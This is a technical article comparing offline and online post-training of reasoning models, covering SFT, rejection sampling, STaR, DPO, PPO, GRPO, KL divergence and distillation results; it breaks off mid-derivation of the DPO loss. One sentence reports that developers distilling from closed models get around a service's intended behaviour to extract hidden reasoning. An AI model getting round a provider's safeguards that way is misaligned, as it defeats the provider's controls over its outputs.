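# Offline and Online Training of Reasoning Models: Learning from Collected Traces and Learning from Sampled Rewards

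## What offline and online training of reasoning models are

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers usually build one in two phases. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model a general command of language and facts. Post-training then changes how the model behaves, including how well it works through problems in mathematics or programming. Post-training for reasoning is broadly either offline or online. Offline training uses written solutions collected beforehand. In online training, the model writes solutions during training, a program scores each one, and the scores determine how the model changes. The choice affects a project's cost and what the finished model can do, including on tasks it was not trained for.

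### Traces, policies, verifiers and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities for the token after that. The loop runs until the model produces a token that marks the end. What comes out is a trace: a written chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. (Papers also use the words trajectory and reasoning chain.) If x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens, the probability of the whole trace is a product:

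π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a small change to each token's probability can greatly change the probability of the whole trace. If every token in a 1,000-token trace has probability 0.99, the model will produce that exact trace about four times in 100,000 attempts. At 0.999 per token, it will produce the trace in more than a third of attempts.

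The symbol π stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models by treating the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the full output as the trajectory. The policy is then the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over next tokens and therefore over whole traces.

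A verifier decides whether an answer is right. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) mentions string matching against a known answer and test cases for code; developers can also train a model to judge answers. The verdict is turned into a numerical reward, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some teams use finer grades, as in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable format and 0 for one that the grading program could not read. Ke and colleagues point out that a verifier that checks only the final answer gives full reward to faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Verifiers that grade each step address this, but the step-by-step labels they need are much more expensive to collect.

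### The usual definition

Ke and colleagues define the two kinds of training by where the supervision comes from. Offline methods get it from traces that have already been collected. Examples are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each token in the traces, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of traces and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Online methods learn directly from questions and the rewards for the chains that the model samples, so they need no collected traces. The standard examples are proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the rewards of several samples for the same question.

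Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarizes online training as a loop that samples several answers to each question, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and repeats with the same questions. The loop requires questions and a verifier but no written solutions. The starting model must solve some of the questions some of the time, because if every sample for a question is wrong, comparing the samples gives no signal for adjusting the model.

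### Three questions behind the two words

The definition sorts the common methods well enough, but it combines three properties that can vary separately: whether the data is fixed or refreshed, who or what produced it, and how much information the training signal provides about each token.

In the strict sense, offline training uses a fixed set of data, while online training refreshes the data as the model learns. In the offline reinforcement learning that *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) describes, the model answers the whole set of questions once, then trains on those answers with no further generation. Such a run is easier to keep stable because changes in the model cannot affect its data, but the best examples in the set generally limit what the model can learn from it. Data can also be refreshed more than once but less often than at every step. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues,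 2025) tested one such schedule, in which the model writes new examples at the start of each epoch, or pass through the training questions.

Text is on-policy if the current model wrote it, and off-policy if it came from any other source, such as a person, a larger model, or an older version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues separate this from the offline/online distinction, which in reinforcement learning usually concerns whether training uses a fixed dataset or keeps collecting new experience. The two distinctions often coincide, which is probably why people confuse them, but they can diverge within a single run. Cheng and colleagues give a clear example: a sample that the model writes in round 5 is on-policy in that round, but becomes off-policy if the training program stores it and reuses it in round 9, even though the run has been online throughout.

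Large online systems drift off-policy even when nobody plans to reuse old samples. Traces for hard problems are long and vary widely in length, so processors would sit idle if they all waited for the slowest trace to finish. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes one remedy, PipelineRL, which keeps text generation running while it sends updated weights to the machines doing the generating. A long trace can then begin under one version of the model and end under a later one.

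Researchers disagree about how much harm stale text does. *Apriel-Reasoner* argues for fresh text because a model's output is highly sensitive to its parameters, so text from another version may be a poor match and can degrade learning. Cheng and colleagues, however, found that keeping old samples raised average accuracy by 1.87 percentage points on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their loss function was designed to work regardless of which model wrote a trace, so the result may not carry over to methods that assume fresh samples. Other researchers deliberately add outside text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) covers several such methods, including LUFFY, which mixes demonstrations from elsewhere with the model's own fresh samples.

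Papers also use "on-policy" loosely. Lambert calls the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, "on-policy" because some of the answers came from the model being trained, though others came from different models. Under the stricter definition, most of that text is off-policy. When a paper describes a method's data as on-policy, it helps to check which model wrote the text and when.

It matters who wrote the training text because each token depends on everything before it. A student model that learns only from a teacher's traces practises only in situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it can end up in a situation its training didn't cover and make further mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to a chess novice watching a grandmaster, who plays superb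 moves but in positions the novice will rarely reach. As Zhao and colleagues stress, off-policy text has the advantage that it can show a model solutions it would hardly ever have produced by itself.

The last difference is the training signal. SFT supplies a target for every token, which is the next token in the given trace. A verifier usually supplies one score for the whole trace, and a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the trace is. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model that answers 21 to an arithmetic question is told that 21 is wrong, but not whether it took the operations in the wrong order or made a calculation error. GRPO, in the form DeepSeek used for its R1 model, gives every token in a trace the same share of credit or blame. PPO trains a second model to estimate the expected reward from each point in the trace, so credit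 can differ from token to token, though the estimates are learned from the same rewards.

The table classifies the main methods by the three questions. These include online DPO, in which the current model generates the candidate answers and a judge ranks them during training, and on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the traces and a teacher model scores every token.

| Method | Fixed or refreshed data? | Who wrote the traces? | What is the signal? |
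|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on collected traces | Fixed | A person or another model (off-policy) | A target for every token |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | Fixed after one round of sampling; refreshed if the developer repeats the round | The model as it was before the round (on-policy at first, then increasingly stale) | The verifier picks the traces; each token in them is then a target |
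| Offline DPO | Fixed | Usually other models or an earlier version (off-policy) | One preference for each pair of whole traces |
| Online DPO | Refreshed | The current model (on-policy) | One preference for each pair of whole traces |
| PPO | Refreshed | The current model or a slightly older version (on-policy or nearly so) | Usually one score per trace, which a learned estimate spreads over the tokens |
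| GRPO | Refreshed | The current model or a slightly older version (on-policy or nearly so) | Usually one score per trace, relative to other samples for the same question |
| On-policy distillation | Refreshed | The student (on-policy) | A teacher's score for every token |

SFT on a teacher's traces and GRPO differ in all three columns, so an experiment that only compares the two cannot show which difference produced the result. Many published comparisons of "SFT and RL" have this form. Chen and colleagues came closer to changing one thing at a time. In addition to ordinary SFT on a larger model's answers, they ran Self-SFT, in which the initial model writes the answers and the researchers keep the correct ones. They also ran versions with fresher data. They wanted to know how much a model forgets of its other abilities. Training on a single batch of self-written answers did not solve the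 forgetting, but using new answers at every epoch reduced it substantially.

### Forward and reverse KL

Much of the argument about these methods turns on a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another, and its value depends on the order in which one takes them. Write p for the target (a teacher, say) and q for the student, and sum over every possible output:

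forward KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

reverse KL = Σ q · log(q / p)

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student and target are identical. Forward KL weights each output by how often the target produces it, so it is large when the student rarely produces outputs that the target produces often. Reverse KL weights each output by how often the student produces it, so it is large when the student often produces outputs that the target hardly ever produces.

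Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of equation by factoring half the time and by a formula 49% of the time, and makes an error in the remaining 1%. Student X spreads its attempts evenly. Student Y has settled on factoring. With natural logarithms the figures are:

| | Factoring | Formula | Error | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49% | 1% | – | – |
| Student X | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
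| Student Y | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL is lower for X. Nearly all of Y's forward KL comes from the formula, which the teacher uses 49 times as often as Y does. That term is 0.49 · log(49), or 1.91, and the factoring term reduces the total slightly. Reverse KL is lower for Y, because X makes an error 33 times as often as the teacher. Someone who only wants right answers would also choose Y, which is right 99% of the time, while X is right two thirds of the time. But Y almost never uses the formula, which could matter on a problem where factoring fails. Researchers call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a region in which a distribution puts much of its probability.

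The direction of the KL is tied to the question of authorship. Forward KL is an average over the target's outputs, so traces from the teacher are enough to estimate it. Reverse KL is an average over the student's outputs, so the student has to write some. Chen and colleagues set out the standard derivations. The SFT loss equals the forward KL from the target to the model plus a term that training cannot change. Reinforcement learning corresponds to reverse KL if the objective includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. Maximizing reward minus that penalty is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the distribution

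π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With rewards of 1 and 0, this target multiplies the weight of every right trace by exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones alone before rescaling. If the starting model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the target is right about 65% of the time. The right traces keep their proportions to one another, and a trace to which the starting model gave zero probability still has zero. In practice a trace may be so improbable that sampling never turns it up, which comes to much the same. Thinking Machines draws the practical conclusion that SFT can add tokens that were outside the model's range, while reverse-KL methods choose among what is already there.

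These identities have limits. The second one depends on the penalty, and Lambert lists several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, whose developers removed it. The labels can also mislead, because a mode-seeking method (reverse KL) can preserve more old knowledge than a mode-covering one (forward KL). Chen and colleagues compared the two on a toy target with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. When the student had a single hump, reverse KL forgot more, as the labels would lead one to expect. By the time the student had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new hump, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. The order reversed when the student had two humps, which is arguably closer to a real language model. It then lost 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL left the old hump largely intact.

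### From written solutions to mixed recipes

Both kinds of training are older than the current reasoning models. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the standard recipe began with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people, and ended with online reinforcement learning. The reward came from a model of human preferences, since most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. In the same year, STaR used correctness to train reasoning. The researchers had a model write solutions, fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. In 2023, DPO made it possible to train on a fixed set of preference pairs without a separate reward model or a sampling loop.

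OpenAI's o1 made online training central to work on reasoning models in September 2024. The company reported that the model kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think when answering, but did not disclose its training method. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with downloadable weights, a published recipe and performance that Ke and colleagues rate as comparable to o1's. The recipe, as Lambert describes it, alternated between offline and online training, though people often cite R1 as the triumph of online training. It began with fine-tuning on more than 100,000 filtered traces, followed by a long run of reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples drawn mostly from the resulting model, and a last stage of reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers had added on-policy distillation at the end to merge a set of specialist models into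 one (nine of them for Kimi K3), though Lambert notes that labs are far from unanimous about using it.

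## Collecting reasoning traces and fine-tuning on them

The most direct way to teach a model to reason is to collect written solutions and train the model to reproduce them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that small models could gain much of a large model's skill this way, and many open projects then copied the method. It involves choosing problems, choosing a source for the solutions, sampling and filtering them, and training the model on the ones that remain.

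### Choosing the problems

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on these steps for *OpenThoughts*, changing one step at a time. In a typical experiment, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on it, and averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. The resulting dataset is called OpenThoughts3.

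The source of the questions made a large difference. Across 27 sources of coding questions, the best gave an average score of 38.8 and the worst 21.6, although DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions. The researchers saw no clear pattern in what made a source good, and simple machine-generated questions sometimes did as well as carefully curated ones. Within a source, harder questions were better. The researchers had a language model rate each question's difficulty and kept the highest-rated ones, or had it answer each question and kept those with the longest answers. These methods beat random selection by about 4 to 6 points.

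The best number of sources to combine is less clear. For code, the two best sources gave a score of 41.3 and the sixteen best only 36.4, so adding variety by including weaker sources made the results worse. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many turns. A model trained on the single best source did well at fixing software bugs but scored only 4.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line. Mixing the four best sources raised that score to 8.2% and made bug fixing only slightly worse. In their largest runs, repeating the same few sources brought diminishing returns, so they added more sources. One or two good sources seem to work best when the target is narrow and the dataset is small, and more sources when the target is broad or the dataset is large.

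### Choosing who writes the solutions

People could write the traces, but Ke and colleagues describe step-by-step human solutions as prohibitively expensive to collect. DeepSeek had annotators rewrite only some of an early model's reasoning in a more natural style, then had another model imitate that style on further examples and people check the results. Most projects have a stronger model, called the teacher, write all the traces. Training on a teacher's traces is a form of distillation. It needs only the teacher's text, so it works without access to the teacher's probabilities and even if the teacher and the model being trained split text into different tokens.

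However, the text has to include the reasoning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* notes that many closed models expose only their final answers. Lambert (2026) writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers who distil from such models have to get around the service's intended behaviour to extract the reasoning, and that data without it is very hard to train on.

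The model with the best benchmark scores is often not the best teacher. In the OpenThoughts3 experiments, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 23 points higher on JEEBench (an engineering entrance exam). Raoof and colleagues also found that the strongest agent was not necessarily the best teacher. Lambert reports that the leading open projects have had great trouble updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that people wouldn't expect. It is therefore worth testing several teachers on a small scale before paying for a million traces.

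### Sampling and filtering

A teacher can answer the same question many times. Guha and colleagues tried 1, 4 and 16 answers per question while keeping the dataset size fixed, so more answers meant fewer questions. The results were close, and they chose 16 because it multiplies the data a good source can supply.

Sampling temperature, which controls how often the teacher picks less likely tokens, also matters. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drew 50,000 mathematics answers from one teacher at temperature 0.6 and another 50,000 at 1.0. Training loss stayed higher on the second set, but the student trained on it scored 1.4 points better on AIME 2024 and 4.2 points better on AIME 2025. (AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition commonly used to test reasoning models.) Doubling the temperature-1.0 set added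 nothing on AIME 2024 and 2.8 points on AIME 2025. The paper's final training schedule starts with the low-temperature traces and adds the high-temperature ones later.

Filtering usually begins with a verifier. To collect training traces for its distilled models, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning traces, and DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other general tasks. The mathematics traces averaged about 6,100 tokens and the code traces about 7,400.

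Guha and colleagues could not show that removing wrong answers helps. They generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. For mathematics, training on a random half of the answers worked better than training on the half that a GPT model had checked. For code and science, some filters did better than random selection, but none clearly beat training on all the answers. The table gives some of their comparisons, with each figure averaged over all eight benchmarks.

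| Step | One option | Score | Another option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of code questions | Best two | 41.3 | Best sixteen | 36.4 |
| Answers per science question (exact duplicates removed) | 16 | 36.2 | 1 | 35.0 |
| Filter on mathematics answers | Random half | 41.6 | Checked by a GPT model | 40.0 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 |
| Teacher for code | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 |

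One plausible explanation is that a long trace with a wrong answer still contains many sound steps, and that filtering for correctness removes hard problems along with bad reasoning. The result may depend on having a strong teacher whose answers are mostly right. It does not justify skipping the verifier when a weak model generates its own training data.

No single length filter works best in every domain either. Keeping the longest answers was the best filter for science, while for mathematics neither long nor short answers had a clear advantage. Raoof and colleagues got better results from training agents on traces with more turns. Nearly everyone removes traces that hit the length limit or repeat themselves, since a student model would learn to do the same.

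### The SFT loss and its gradient

Training then raises the probability of every token in the surviving traces. For a question x and a trace with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the student's probability for the token and the sum runs over all n tokens. The sum is zero only if the student gives each token probability 1.

When the traces come from a teacher, lowering this loss amounts to lowering the forward KL divergence from teacher to student. Yan and colleagues stress that this is an approximation, because the exact calculation would require every trace the teacher might write, and developers use a sampled trace instead. A single trace represents the teacher's distribution very roughly, which is a reason to sample several.

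The loss changes the student more when the student assigns a low probability to the token in the trace. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token in the trace has probability p, one training step pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. The upward push is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, so it is 99 times as strong for the less likely token. Most of the learning therefore comes from tokens that had low probability, and most of the probability they gain comes from the alternatives that had been most likely.

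Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, consider this dangerous. They describe the gradient as growing like 1/p, without limit, as a token becomes less likely. That is true of the derivative with respect to the token's probability, but the conversion from scores to probabilities cancels most of the growth, so the gradient on the token's score never exceeds 1 in size. Their practical concern still holds, because a mislabelled or badly mismatched token gets a gradient close to that maximum. They also found that a few outlier tokens determine whether a trace is foreign to a student model. Grammar dictates most tokens, and differences in style show up in connecting words, so much of a student's training can go into learning to write "however" instead of "but".

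Their remedy gives less weight to tokens that are unlikely for the student. Yan and colleagues do nearly the opposite and favour traces to which the student assigns low probability but the teacher assigns high probability. The student's probability alone cannot distinguish tokens worth learning from noise. An unexpected token is probably worth learning if the teacher was confident, but may be noise if the teacher was unsure.

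### Training on the model's own correct answers

A developer without a teacher can use the model itself. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, set out the procedure:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples and have it write a solution to every problem in the training set.
2. Keep the solutions that end in the right answer.
3. For each problem it got wrong, put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and ask for a solution again. Keep the solution if it now reaches that answer, and delete the hint from the training example.
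4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Repeat from the first step with the new model, until accuracy stops rising.

Restarting from the original model in each round reduces overfitting. Without the hint, a problem the model never solves would add nothing to the training data. With GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, STaR reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that was fine-tuned to answer directly. On addition problems of up to five digits, accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, after starting near zero on all but the shortest sums.

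Rejection sampling, the simpler version without hints, samples several solutions per problem, discards the wrong ones, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. DeepSeek did this between its two stages of reinforcement learning.

This looks like supervised learning, but its first step is also a step of reinforcement learning. Let r(y) be 1 if trace y has the right answer and 0 if it does not. The model's expected reward on a question is J = Σ π(y | x) · r(y), summed over all possible traces. A policy-gradient method changes the model in the direction that increases J fastest. Because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, that direction is

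∇J = average over the model's own samples of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

If the developer draws N samples, the estimate is 1/N times the sum of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over them. Every wrong sample has r = 0 and drops out, leaving the sum of ∇ log π over the correct samples. This is the SFT gradient on those samples with the sign reversed, because SFT reduces a loss and reinforcement learning increases a reward. If two of eight samples are right, training makes those two more likely, and the six failures don't affect the direction of the step. The failures lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one, and the model gets no information about which of them were nearly right.

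The equivalence is exact only when the samples come from the current model. STaR takes many steps on each batch, so after the first update it is training on samples from an older model. It also uses the single most likely solution to each problem instead of the random samples the formula requires, and solutions written with a hint don't come from the model's normal distribution. Keeping a fixed number of correct traces per problem also changes the method, because a problem solved once in eight attempts then counts as much as one solved every time, whereas in the formula the easier problem supplies eight times as many traces.

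The filter checks only the final answer, so it also keeps traces that reach the right answer through wrong steps. *RL-STaR* (2024) shows that, in a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning, such traces become rarer with each round if the starting model is good enough. This is reassuring about the loop in principle, but it doesn't establish how many rounds a real model would need.

### How far distilled traces carry a model

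DeepSeek's own comparison provided the strongest early evidence for training on a teacher's traces. The company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available base model, on the 800,000 examples described above for two or three passes. Separately, it trained the same base model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps on problems in mathematics, code and science. All scores in the table are percentages for a single attempt.

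| Benchmark | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 57.2 | 40.2 |

Smaller distilled models also did well. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that was not trained to reason at length. Reinforcement learning alone was less reliable for small models. In DeepSeek's early attempts, a 7-billion-parameter model made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat itself as its answers grew longer. But a later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

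The comparison is fair for someone who has a teacher and wants a good small model. It is a poor test of imitation against reinforcement learning in general, because the distilled model benefits from reinforcement learning already done on a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek reports using 142,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero and R1, and another 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. The student's developer needs only the text that the teacher produced. Someone still has to train the first teacher, and *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

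Guha and colleagues later improved the recipe. Scores rose steadily as they enlarged their datasets from 316 to 31,600 examples, and they then scaled the best recipe to 1.2 million. Their successive 7-billion-parameter models, trained on larger and better datasets, scored 12.7% on AIME 2025 with 17,000 examples, 25.3% with 114,000, and 38.7% with a million. The final model scored 53.3% with only a fifth more data than the one before it, so most of that last gain probably came from better questions and a better teacher. The final model also beat DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 12.4 points over twelve benchmarks, without reinforcement learning on the student.

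Those results may come partly from the new questions or the teacher's knowledge rather than the written reasoning. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the written reasoning. They had one teacher answer the same questions twice, once briefly and once with a full trace, and trained students of five sizes on one kind of answer or the other. On mathematics and open-ended questions, 3-billion-parameter students trained on traces matched or came close to 14-billion-parameter students trained on short answers. The benefit was smaller and less consistent on general multiple-choice questions. Traces also take more compute to train on and to generate. For a fixed amount of training compute, mixtures of short answers and traces were often the most efficient choice, but traces alone never were.

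By 2026 the best small distilled models scored well above DeepSeek's. Yan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student on 448,000 traces, and it reached 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. Its AIME 2024 score was 16 points higher than that of DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model from a year earlier. The student had already been through its developer's post-training, so its scores are not due to the traces alone.

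Raoof and colleagues extended the method to agents. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 100,000 traces raised its average on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. That average was a record among models of that size and generation with open training data. The model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, rose from 29.1% to 54.0%. Other teams had used reinforcement learning to train two models from the same base. Those models averaged about 27%, but each was trained on only 4,500 tasks.

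Trace distillation has become a smaller part of the training recipes for the strongest open models. Lambert sees it as a way to start training a model, especially in a new field, using on the order of a million prompts. Developers then generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning, which now contributes more to final performance than it used to. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that developers still use plain fine-tuning on teacher text, alongside newer methods in which teacher models score the student's output.

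### Compounding error

A student that learns only from a teacher's traces gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) calls this problem exposure bias, its standard name.

Long traces make this worse. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of making an error on each token, independently. The chance that a 5,000-token trace contains no error is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the training data contains no examples of recovering from an error, more than 99% of the student's traces of this length will at some point reach a context unlike those in its training data, where further errors are more likely.

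*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a worst-case bound on the distance between the teacher's and student's distributions over whole traces, and this bound grows with the square of the number of reasoning steps. Under the paper's assumption, however, that distance can grow at most in proportion to length, since the two models agree until their first difference. The squared bound is better read as a limit on the number of faulty steps. If a student goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each step, and every step after its first mistake is also wrong, a 100-step trace has up to about 5 faulty steps on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake stayed isolated. Doubling the length to 200 steps quadruples the limit to about 20.

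Reasoning traces give good reason to doubt the worst case's assumption that mistakes are permanent. In its traces, R1 often reconsiders earlier steps. During the reinforcement learning of its predecessor, R1-Zero, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. When DeepSeek selected traces for R1's initial training, it preferred ones with reflection and verification. A student trained on such traces sees many examples of a model noticing a mistake and fixing it.

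If the student in the first example repairs 90% of its errors, the chance that a 5,000-token trace has no unrepaired error rises from 0.7% to about 61%. If it repairs 99%, the chance rises to 95%. The high scores of distilled models are consistent with this kind of recovery, although scores alone cannot show whether a student often repairs its errors or rarely makes them.

A teacher's traces show recovery only from the teacher's own mistakes. A weaker student makes different mistakes and may not recognize them. Yan and colleagues found that their student's outputs diverged from the training traces, in length for example, and sometimes entered unexpected states that led to wrong answers. To fix this, they had the student write full solutions, cut each one off at a random point, and had the teacher finish it. They then fine-tuned the student on the continuations that passed a quality check.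 A small amount of this data improved accuracy further and made the answers more concise.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. In one example, the student, an 8-billion-parameter model, ran a shell command whose output broke a requirement of the task. The teacher took over, identified the problem in the output, corrected the command, checked the resulting file and finished the task. Only the teacher's actions became training targets, so the student learned to recover from its mistake without learning to make it. The data is still a fixed set of traces, but it now starts from states the student actually reaches.

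### When teacher and student do not match

Some traces are too far from what a student can write. *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (2026) notes that small students may struggle to learn from a large teacher's long reasoning, even though such traces raise accuracy overall. The smallest students in Boizard and colleagues' work fit this description, since short answers remained competitive with traces on general multiple-choice questions for models below 1.5 billion parameters.

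Teachers differ in style as well as skill. In an extreme case from the OpenThoughts3 experiments, students that learned code from Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 0.5 on the code benchmarks, against 29.5 for students of QwQ-32B. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes a growing body of work on teacher–student compatibility, according to which good traces must be varied and informative while staying close enough to what the student would write. QwQ-32B comes from the same family as its students, which may have helped. But a shared family is not essential, since Yan and colleagues got their results with a Qwen student and an OpenAI teacher that has a different architecture and vocabulary.

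A mismatch between the traces and the model can lower its score on some benchmarks even as its average rises. In *RASFT*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one expert solution to each of 10,000 problems. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 32.4% to 51.5% and its average over six benchmarks also rose, but its score on the much harder AIME 2024 fell from 7.3% to 1.9%. They suggest that imitating a single path suppresses the model's own ways of reasoning. Their method adds the model's own correct solutions and relies less on the expert's where the model already succeeds, which brought the AIME score to 8.8%. An earlier method that only reduces the weight of unlikely tokens reached 9.0%, so most of the recovery on this model may have come from imitating the expert less strongly. The model's own solutions mattered more on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where removing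 them lowered the average score by 2.7 points.

The format of the solutions can do similar harm. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) warns that SFT on concise solutions penalizes a model's existing long reasoning and can cause it to collapse. A developer can catch this by comparing answer lengths before and after training, and by reporting the hardest benchmark separately from the average. Training loss is a poor substitute for either check, as the temperature experiment showed. Low scores can also come from software faults, which have weakened some published SFT baselines.

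## Training on fixed sets of right and wrong answers: DPO and offline reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling discards every wrong trace, and training on only the correct ones can make wrong traces more likely too. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-Chat on its own correct solutions to grade-school word problems, and the probability of its wrong solutions rose nearly as much as that of the right ones. Right and wrong solutions share most of their vocabulary and many of their steps, so training on one also raises the probability of the other. DPO and offline reinforcement learning use the wrong traces as well, to teach the model to favor the right ones. Both use traces that the developer collects and scores before training.

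### From samples to pairs

To build pairs, a developer has a model write several traces for each problem and checks them with a verifier. Each pair consists of a right trace and a wrong trace for the same problem, which researchers call the chosen and rejected responses. Pang and colleagues drew 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and got 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

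A problem yields a pair only if the model's samples include both a right and a wrong answer. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the chance that eight samples include both is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 34% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Most problems that are very hard or very easy for the model therefore drop out unless the developer draws more samples.

Some of the hard problems can be kept. Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the right answers, so every problem had at least one. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to compare each wrong trace with a reference solution and find the first wrong step. A trace then earns partial credit for the steps before the error, so even eight wrong traces can get different scores. This method raised average performance, though not on every benchmark.

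A mistake in the reference answers does more harm here than in SFT, because it can swap the chosen and rejected traces. In *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared each reference answer in mathematics with DeepSeek-R1's most common answer and consulted OpenAI's o4-mini when the two disagreed. They discarded the question if all three answers differed.

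### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is to find the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. Maximizing this is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the target distribution given earlier, π* = π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z, so the best policy is π* itself. Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every trace the model could write. DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

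r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The reward of a trace is thus a log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the trace is under the best policy than under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the problem.

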